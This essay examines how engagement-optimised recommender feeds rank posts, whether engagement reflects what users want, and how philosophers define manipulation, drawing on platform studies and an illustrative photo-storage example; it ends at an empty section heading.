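# Can people resist AI-driven platforms built to hold their attention, and when is holding attention manipulation?

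## Engagement-optimised platforms and the argument that they cannot be resisted

An engagement-optimised platform is an online service that chooses what to show each user by predicting what that user will watch, click, answer or share. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X work this way to a large extent, and some chatbots now learn from similar signals. Engineers call the software that makes these choices a recommender system, and they use "engagement" to mean measured activity on the service (viewing time, clicks, replies, shares and return visits). Instagram and Twitter (now X) moved to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

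Critics say these services are part of an "attention economy". *Pay Attention* (Michel and Gandon, 2024) defines the market at the centre of this economy as one where businesses compete to capture and retain people's focused mental engagement. Users supply the attention, and advertisers pay for it.

The strong form of the critics' argument is that the platforms manipulate people, that they do it better than any human persuader could, and that neither individuals nor the wider culture can learn to resist them. This argument combines claims about engineering, ethics, psychology and history, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The engineering claim is the best documented.

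### How a feed gets its order

A feed has to load in well under a second, which is too little time for a large platform to assess every post for each user. Software therefore starts with a quick, rough cut from all available posts to a few hundred candidates, as Arvind Narayanan (2023) describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. On X, some candidates come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a site-wide search for posts that match the user's history, as X (2026) explained in the documentation it released with its code in May.

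A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post, including the chances that the user will like, reply to, linger on or report it. These predictions are based mostly on how similar people reacted to similar posts in the past. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained LinkedIn's model on up to 1,000 posts that each member had recently seen and on how the member responded to each.

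The last step is arithmetic. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation based on X's older ranking software, gives the rule in one line:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

For each possible action k, pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes it and wₖ is the weight the company gives it. The sum S is the post's score, and posts with higher scores appear first.

Suppose a company has two posts to place, and it gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15. The numbers in this example are made up.

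| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25 |
| An insult | 0.04 | 0.03 | (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.03) = 0.49 |

The insult ranks first. With equal weights, the friend's news would have ranked first, by 0.11 to 0.07, but the order flips once a reply counts for more than three likes. The company can produce this ranking without favouring insults, simply by deciding that replies matter a lot.

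Companies decide how much each kind of engagement counts when they rank posts. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 counted one reply as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. Facebook's 2018 formula, built around what the company called "meaningful social interactions", gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Narayanan reports that Facebook noticed in 2019 that its viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 the following year. It left the weight on comments high.

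Publishers noticed the change too. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal Facebook documents quoting an email from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed. He complained that a post listing things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and pieces about animals struggled. You would expect this pattern from the formula, but one post cannot establish an average effect, and Peretti was not a neutral witness because BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook traffic.

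Outsiders know more about the structure of these formulas than about their current weights. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that Twitter kept the weights separate from the code because its engineers changed them so often. X's 2026 documentation describes the weighted sum but omits the weights.

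The predictions these platforms make are easy to overrate. By Narayanan's account, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. He argues that the systems are powerful in aggregate, because they are good at finding posts that will do well with very many people and at matching niche posts to the few who care. The models find patterns in records of behaviour and contain no theory of human weakness. Michel and Gandon, who are far more alarmed than Narayanan, agree that a model can exploit what a psychologist would call a bias without representing it as a bias.

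### Why advertising favours engagement

Most of these services are free and sell advertising, so users who stay longer and return more often see more advertisements. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent attention they can sell.

There is also a statistical reason to optimise for engagement, which would apply even to a well-intentioned platform. A company may care about revenue, or about whether its users are glad they came, but it cannot trace either back to the decision to show one person one post. It can measure engagement with every post within seconds, so it uses engagement as a proxy for what it cares about. Narayanan thinks this is why almost every social media recommender has engagement as its primary objective. Researchers are working on optimising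 for long-term satisfaction directly, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that sparse data and slow feedback still make this difficult in practice.

Ranking raises the metrics it targets. Cunningham and colleagues collect several experiments in which a platform gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months in 2020. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else. These experiments compare a whole production system with a simpler feed, so they can't isolate the effect of engagement prediction. Improvements to an existing ranker have a much smaller effect. LinkedIn's new model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, though across 1.2 billion members that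 is still a lot of hours. None of these measurements can establish whether members wanted to spend that time.

### How far real systems depart from a single objective

The weighted sum is the core of a ranking system but often a small part of its code. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms. Many are quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for example on whether it is spam, clickbait or informative. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also surveyed users about particular posts, asking, for instance, whether a post was worth their time. Since only a few users see such a question, a model has to predict how everyone else would have answered. Its predictions are rather poor, and one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2.

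Other terms lower a post's rank. X gives negative weights to the predicted chances that a user will block, mute or report, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise crowd the feed, and filters out spam and gore. In the made-up example, if the insult has a 0.01 chance of being reported and reports have a weight of −30, its score falls to 0.19 and the friend's news takes first place. Facebook went further for politics in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

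So the algorithm's code does not maximise engagement, but the business may still do so. Many of these additions help keep people on the service over a longer period. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. In the opposite test, Facebook gave some users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, and they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Even a company that cared only about retention would therefore have kept the quality terms.

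The two aims can conflict. Early in 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, and according to Narayanan the company launched a weaker one. Facebook kept some of the demotion but did not accept the full drop in use. This is one decision at one company, but it is probably a fair picture of how much influence these extra signals have.

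### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of this argument comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1971 essay on how to design organisations, quoted at length in *Stand Out of Our Light* (Williams, 2018), he pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon wanted better filters and was not complaining about manipulation. A recommender system is in one sense the filter he asked for, and people do need one. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it ranked its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it. Later critics accept the need for filtering but object to whose purposes the filter serves.

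James Williams worked as a strategist at Google before he turned to philosophy, and his objection starts from the dashboards he saw there, which counted views, clicks and time on site. He says nobody wakes up wanting to spend as much time as possible on social media, so a product built to raise those counts serves goals its users do not share. He compares it to a satnav that keeps taking the driver to the wrong address, and calls this "adversarial persuasion". In *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, taken from the prize essay behind the book, he argues that designers increasingly exploit psychological vulnerabilities and favour our impulses over our intentions.

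Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made a similar case to a US Senate subcommittee in 2019. He emphasised unequal power: the company knows a great deal about the user and the user knows very little about the company, yet the relationship is treated as an ordinary bargain between equals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a different worry in *Human Compatible*, published the same year. He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by changing a person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict, as well as by finding what the person already likes.

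Put together, and stated more baldly than any of these writers states it, the argument has four premises:

1. The systems select items for their power to capture attention, and not for what users want.
2. Capturing attention in this way is manipulation.
3. The systems are better at it than people are.
4. Users and their culture cannot learn to resist in time.

The conclusion that people cannot resist depends mostly on the claim about learning, especially the words "in time". Whether the capture is manipulation bears on whether anyone has done wrong, but hardly on whether people can escape, because an honest temptation can be harder to resist than a manipulative one. Superhuman skill is not enough to support the conclusion either, since a chess program can beat every living player and anyone can still decline to play it.

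Williams makes the fullest case that people cannot resist these platforms. People used to have years, sometimes generations, to adopt a new medium, study it and adapt. New products now reach millions of users within months, and their makers keep changing them, so users live on what he calls a "treadmill of incompetence". He adds that religion and custom once limited how people spent their time, and that modern Western societies threw out many of the useful limits along with the oppressive ones, leaving each person to build their own. This is plausible as history, but Williams supports it with analogies and personal stories more than with data, and he describes the book himself as "more exploration than argument". He also stops short of concluding that resistance is impossible. He says he does not believe it is already too late, though he thinks the chance to act is closing fast.

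### What counts as resistance

Resistance here means bringing one's use of a platform closer to one's reflective preference, with bearable difficulty. A reflective preference is what a person would choose for their own time on calm consideration. A usable definition has to fall between two readings of "cannot resist". The claim is plainly false if it means that nobody ever puts the phone down, and nearly trivial if it means that most people find doing so harder than they would like.

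On this definition, using a platform less is not always a success. Someone who watches two hours of TikTok a night, and would choose the same two hours after thinking it over calmly, has nothing to resist. If a person deletes the app and loses touch with all their friends, the loss may outweigh the benefit of using it less.

People can resist individually, collectively or through institutions. An individual can learn how feeds work, mute accounts or set a daily limit. Users can also act together, as they did in 2022 when an outcry over changes to Instagram forced the company to reverse some of them. Legislatures, courts and regulators can change the product or its defaults for everyone. These levels differ most in who bears the burden. A fourteen-year-old who quits a platform on her own loses her classmates' conversation, but she loses much less if the whole class quits together. If a law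 turns off autoplay for her, she doesn't have to do anything. This still counts as resistance, as long as she ends up spending her evenings more as she would have chosen.

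## Whether engagement measures what people want

According to the first premise, these systems select items for their power to capture attention, not for what users want. The contrast matters only if people often engage with things they do not want, and economists in a long tradition doubt that they do. On their view, someone who chooses one option over another shows a preference for it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) distinguishes this "revealed preference" from a "stated preference", which is what people say they prefer when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, so if you watched forty cooking videos last week, the software is more likely to show you another.

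### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after you have eaten nearly all of them. You may love chips, or you may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the amount you ate, though if it had been salad, a refill would probably be welcome.

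Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and shows the user a feed one item at a time. After each item, the reflective self still wants another with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v on average, but viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing, and the user still gives up W for each one.

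The impulsive self reacts only to the item just consumed. The item appeals to it with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … comes to p/(1−p). That is one extra item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. For a user who opens the app, this gives:

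Expected items per session = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Suppose q is 0.8, so the user wants five items, and each of those is worth 3 and costs 1. These numbers are made up, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Moreishness (p) | Extra items | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
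| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 if the user came | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would run to 24 items and leave the user 9 points worse off. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user stays away. If a company kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow from 5 items to 14, and then the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, along this path, sessions are longest exactly when the user's net value has fallen to zero.

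Suppose the company had improved its content instead, so that the reflective self wanted 14 items and the impulsive self played no part. The session would be just as long but worth 28 to the user rather than 1, so no one could tell the two cases apart from session length alone.

The model assumes a well-intentioned company, so the trouble comes purely from reading behaviour as preference.

Moreish content is not always bad for the user, since tempting things are often enjoyable too. If the value of each item in the example rose from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, the user would be best off with p at about 0.55. Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when no impulsive self is involved. Someone may spend an hour on a series of instructional videos when one short video would have solved the problem. In the model, maximising engagement fails users only if the most engaging content is more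 moreish than the best content, or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

This shows that more use can mean less value, but not how often it does. Nobody has published an estimate of p for TikTok. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's "actual" ones, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute.

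### What users say about the posts they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on Twitter in February 2023, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and rated what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Because every participant rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results. The chronological set also accounts for the possibility that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts.

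The tweets the ranking picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. (This unit measures how much the ratings vary; researchers often treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as moderate.) They were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

The ranked feed kept people on Twitter for longer, but users said they preferred it to the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations overall. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. Readers felt angrier after the ranked feed's tweets, by 0.27, but also slightly happier, by 0.12.

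Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Critics who appeal to what people would choose on reflection have to accept that people may choose a feed that filters out their opponents but not hostility towards them.

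The audit has limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and choosing ten tweets from about twenty is much easier than ranking a whole platform. Twitter, now X, has since replaced the software the audit tested.

A study of the newer X suggests where the gap might come from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to score the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from this pool tended slightly against them (−0.15). Most of the mismatch was among Democrats (−0.23, against −0.04 for Republicans), and in a replication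 the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well but replies matched them much less well, presumably because people reply to things they want to argue with. If so, a formula that weights replies heavily would show people more posts they want to argue with. This is plausible, but the study analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people and did not test the mechanism experimentally. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly reports that when users configured a feed by their own values, its order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feed. However, values are a loose guide to what people want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football.

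### The case for trusting behaviour

Engagement also rises when a system gets better at finding things people like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. By the end, the second group had watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles than the first.

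The details suggest that the improved recommender matched subscribers with titles better, and they show little sign of harm. A recommender with little data on a title tends to fall back on the big hits, and the improved version moved recommendations from the hits towards moderately popular titles. Plays per visit rose by 0.47%, which suggests that fewer people opened Netflix and found nothing to watch. Subscribers also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, and the number of titles they watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%.

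The average title did not clearly improve. The share of plays that lasted 30 minutes and the share of positive ratings fell slightly, while most other measures of average quality did not change. Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, think the extra plays were probably ones that would not otherwise have happened. People usually get less from extra viewing than from what they would have watched anyway, so a lower average need not mean a loss of self-control. But the experiment did not measure whether subscribers were glad they had watched more, so it cannot rule out some moreishness.

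Defenders can also point out that people come back. Impulse might explain watching a tenth video at midnight, but it less naturally explains opening an app every day for years. Cunningham and colleagues treat retention (how often people return) as a measure of active choice, and found strong evidence that engagement ranking increases retention. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that moving X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement. Even in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so anyone who keeps visiting must expect to gain on balance.

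Claiming that people don't want what they choose to watch invites the charge of paternalism. If a woman watches three hours of home renovation videos on a Sunday and an academic concludes that she did not really want to, the academic needs a very good reason for claiming to know better. Her agreement in a survey may not be enough, because telling a researcher that you would like more documentaries takes little effort, whereas watching one takes an evening. Economists worry that stated preferences predict behaviour badly and that respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. Small changes in wording can also shift the answers.

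Users may not have a settled preference for the platform to override. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) observes that users often know too little about the available items to have fully formed preferences, and that they develop these partly by using the system. Leisure also doesn't have to be improving, and many people, if asked in a calm moment, would defend their right to watch things of little value.

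### What behaviour leaves open

The charge of paternalism holds against anyone who wants to replace users' judgement with their own, but it is much weaker against someone who asks users what they want. The standard is then what users themselves prefer on reflection, and renovation videos meet it if a user still wants them after thinking it over calmly.

A company that relies on users' behaviour still has to use judgement, because that behaviour conflicts. The same user may reply to a post, mute its author and set a daily limit on the app, and the company has to decide which of these acts to treat as the user's preference. In 2012, for example, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, so clicks had evidently been a poor guide even to what would bring people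 back.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) takes the philosophical version of this reply from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that we cannot learn what people prefer from their choices alone. We also need to hear from them, through introspection and discussion. The essay focuses on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another video. Behavioural data cannot distinguish someone who watches gladly from someone who watches while wishing to stop.

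The distinction between what people choose and what they want could be used to dismiss any choice a critic dislikes. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. This definition is a useful safeguard because critics can be asked to show that one of these conditions was missing. If a user knew what she was getting, had alternatives and could stop, there is no reason to discount her choice.

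A user's return shows only that the service is better than nothing. In the table above, the user with p at 0.9 returns every time for a value of 1, although the same company could have offered 10. Users also do not always decide to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a video embedded in another app reaches people whose reflective selves never had the chance to refuse it.

People report regret in roughly the pattern the model would predict. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), participants rated their regret about individual social media sessions. Their regret correlated weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with how far the session seemed to overrun what they had intended (0.48). Average regret was highest for YouTube and TikTok and lowest for LinkedIn. Participants reported both their regret and the overrun themselves, so a bad mood could have inflated both. Regret can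 also be mistaken, as when someone feels guilty at midnight about an evening she would happily repeat. Nor does a lack of regret show that an app is beneficial, since a person who never opens it won't regret it either.

An economist would find evidence more convincing if it did not rely on opinions alone. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes two experiments. In the first, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension, which hid rude or hostile posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. That group spent about 9% less time on Facebook. Judged by revealed preference, the extension made Facebook worse for them.

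The second experiment, a survey of 4,120 people, cast doubt on that reading. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much money they would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts. The results were mixed, but for some toxic posts, people wanted extra payment to read similar content even though they were curious about it. Economists usually prefer prices to satisfaction scores as evidence of what people want.

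Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a field experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds around the 2024 presidential election. The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The third feed limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did. The result is modest, Bluesky leans left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, but the experiment suggests that the most engaging feed is not necessarily the most enjoyable.

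Surveys may be better at revealing a gap between what people say they want and what they choose than at showing a company how to close it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people, and the researchers concluded that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement engagement ranking. However, I expect most people would design a healthier feed for an imaginary person than they would choose for themselves.

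### How large a gap the premise needs

In much of what recommenders do, engagement and preference are not opposites. Netflix's improvements seem to have helped people find things they liked, and Twitter's users slightly preferred its ranked feed overall. But the critics need only a weaker claim, that for some content and some users the ranking favours items those users would pass over on reflection. Political tweets in 2023 fit that description on average, and so do some toxic posts.

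Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to identify moreish content. It could insert a pause into the feed. People who are enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, while people who are merely hooked will tend to leave, so a large drop in use after the pause is a sign of moreish content. The company could also switch on autoplay and compare subjects. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

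Engagement can match what a person wants at some times of day but not others. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) imagines someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. A service that maximises listening will serve this person badly by playing the singer during working hours, though the same songs may be what the person wants in the evening.

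Averages over all users can easily hide such cases. Suppose a ranked feed gives nine people in ten a slightly better evening, but takes up two hours a night that the tenth wanted for something else. The average satisfaction score could go up even though the premise would still be true of her.

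## What manipulation is

The second premise is that capturing attention through engagement ranking is manipulation. A gap between what people engage with and what they prefer does not establish this by itself. A bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street also sells people things they had not planned to buy, but few would call this manipulation. The premise needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have offered several.

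The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good arguments. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but they have little obvious in common. Exaggeration misleads Tonya, but Irving can nag her without saying anything false or hiding anything. Much of the dispute over what manipulation is comes from trying to cover both tactics with one definition.

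### One sale, five kinds of influence

Suppose a photo-storage company wants a customer, Maria, to move from its free plan to a paid one at £36 a year.

The company could use rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering people reasons they can think about and evaluate. For example, the company could list what each plan costs, show Maria how much space she has left and explain how to cancel, and she may well say no.

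The company could coerce Maria by blocking downloads and threatening to delete the only copies of her photos tonight unless she pays. Coercion works by leaving a person only one acceptable option. Maria reasons soundly when she pays, and she knows exactly what the company is doing. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) ties coercion more closely to force and the threat of force, though he would also call it coercion when an employer threatens to fire anyone who won't work on Saturdays.

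A platform could deceive a user, which means intentionally giving her a false belief. Telling her that her storage is full when it is half empty would be a lie. Advertising a plan at "just £3 a month" and leaving out a compulsory fee would deceive her without saying anything false. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one way of manipulating people, while Sunstein discusses the two separately but accepts that they overlap.

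The company could nudge her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. The company might preselect the cheapest plan that fits her photos, or it might preselect the most expensive one and count on her not to look. For Susser and colleagues, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in people's decision-making, so preselecting the most expensive plan is manipulative, but preselecting the cheapest probably isn't. Some defenders of nudges reply that every screen has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

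Finally, the company could manipulate her. Maria taps "no thanks", and a photo of her late grandmother appears full-screen above the words "Isn't she worth £3 a month?" The button for refusing now reads "No, I don't care about my memories". The company has not lied, because it has already told her that her photos are safe on the free plan, and she can still refuse with one tap. But it is now trying to make her feel guilty instead of giving her reasons to pay.

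### Four definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This explains why people feel tricked when they find out. The definition also fits cases where the influence depends on personal data. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. If a lender used similar data to advertise to people on the night they were most desperate for money, those people would have no easy way of knowing why the advertisement had appeared.

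But some manipulation is open, as in the example of the grandmother's photo. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) collects examples from other philosophers. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. An office worker is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. Without hiding why, he drinks in front of her and keeps offering her drinks until she relapses.

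Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They argue that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other. Klenk objects that whether you were manipulated would then depend on what you noticed. If a car salesman played on a buyer's pride and the buyer noticed, it would not count as manipulation. Klenk also worries that this view encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman still attempted manipulation. That seems fair, but it does not cover the office worker, who never tried to hide anything and got what he wanted.

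Sunstein's definition does not require secrecy. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he called an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In 2025, he defined manipulation as influence that does not respect that capacity. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would be a clear case, because viewers would have no chance to think about it. The definition also covers the father and the grandmother's photo.

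However, the definition may cover too much. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets appeal to fear and may give smokers no new information, and someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify. Neither is obviously manipulation. Sunstein points out in a footnote that his definition may also miss some cases. It is appropriate for attraction to a food to be automatic, so using vivid associations to change it could be manipulative even though the person had nothing to deliberate about. He leaves the word "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because how much thought is enough depends on the decision. This is sensible, since a mortgage deserves more thought than a chocolate bar, but it means two people can accept the definition and still disagree about most hard cases. Sunstein is clear about one of them in the American Academy of Sciences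 and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he includes getting people to spend hours on social media among the things manipulation can do.

The philosopher Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In a 1996 paper he argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Iago in *Othello* is the classic example. He gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. Maria's guilt is also unjustified, because her photos were never at risk.

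Nagging is harder to explain on this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may wear a parent down without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version therefore defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and counts akrasia, or acting against your own better judgement, as a mistake. By this definition, the teenager has manipulated a parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But a parent might also reasonably decide that buying the phone is better than another month of nagging, which would not be a mistake. Philosophers in this tradition also disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the manipulator. Software has no opinions about Maria's guilt, so only the factual standard could apply to it.

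Klenk's own definition depends on how the influencer chooses a method. You act manipulatively if you try to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method without caring whether that method shows them any reasons they may have for doing it. His example is the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but the same reminders are manipulative if the designers would have used anything that raised engagement.

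Klenk's definition covers the open cases easily, but it also covers much of ordinary life, including much of what parents do with small children and much ordinary selling. It can even cover honest information. Suppose the photo company tested a fair price comparison against the grandmother's photo, and kept the comparison only because it sold more plans. By Klenk's definition, the company has acted manipulatively, although it gave Maria good reasons. Klenk accepts that his category is broad but replies that it is morally neutral, so whether a piece of manipulation is wrong is a separate question. That answers the objection, but it means that critics of platforms could show that a feed is manipulative in Klenk's sense without showing that anyone had done wrong.

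Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be doing the right thing.

Applied to Maria, the definitions give different answers:

| What the company does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Lack of respect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Induced mistake (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
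|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices so that she can judge | No | No | No | No |
| Preselects the dearest plan and hopes she won't look | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she wrongly assumes it suits her | Yes |
| Shows the grandmother's photo | No | Yes | Yes, misplaced guilt | Yes |
| Asks every day until she gives in | No | Probably | Only if she pays against her own judgement | Yes |
| Compares prices only because this sells best | No | No | No | Yes |

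Some philosophers think no definition will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, such as playing on a person's vulnerabilities or being hard to see through, and that no single feature is essential.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Now suppose that a program, not a person, chose the grandmother's photo. It generated 200 versions of the upgrade screen, showed them to random groups of customers and kept the one that sold the most plans. Maria would see the same screen either way. This process automates A/B testing, the standard way of comparing designs. In Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), Klenk describes how a designer who only wants a "good" website can end up with a dark pattern, a design that tricks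 or pressures people.

People can apparently manipulate each other without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which some part of her wants, but she doesn't consciously plan it. Small children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require. Marcia Baron argues that, for manipulation, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it.

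If manipulation requires intention, the program does not manipulate Maria, and a company could make almost any tactic acceptable by letting software discover it. But without any such requirement, a glitch that showed one customer a sad photo would count as manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk proposes asking instead whether the influence is accidental. YouTube's recommender is optimised to keep people watching, so its influence is not accidental, even if no one intended a particular video to keep a particular viewer up late. Likewise, the photo company's screen is there because it works on people like Maria.

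### Four things to measure

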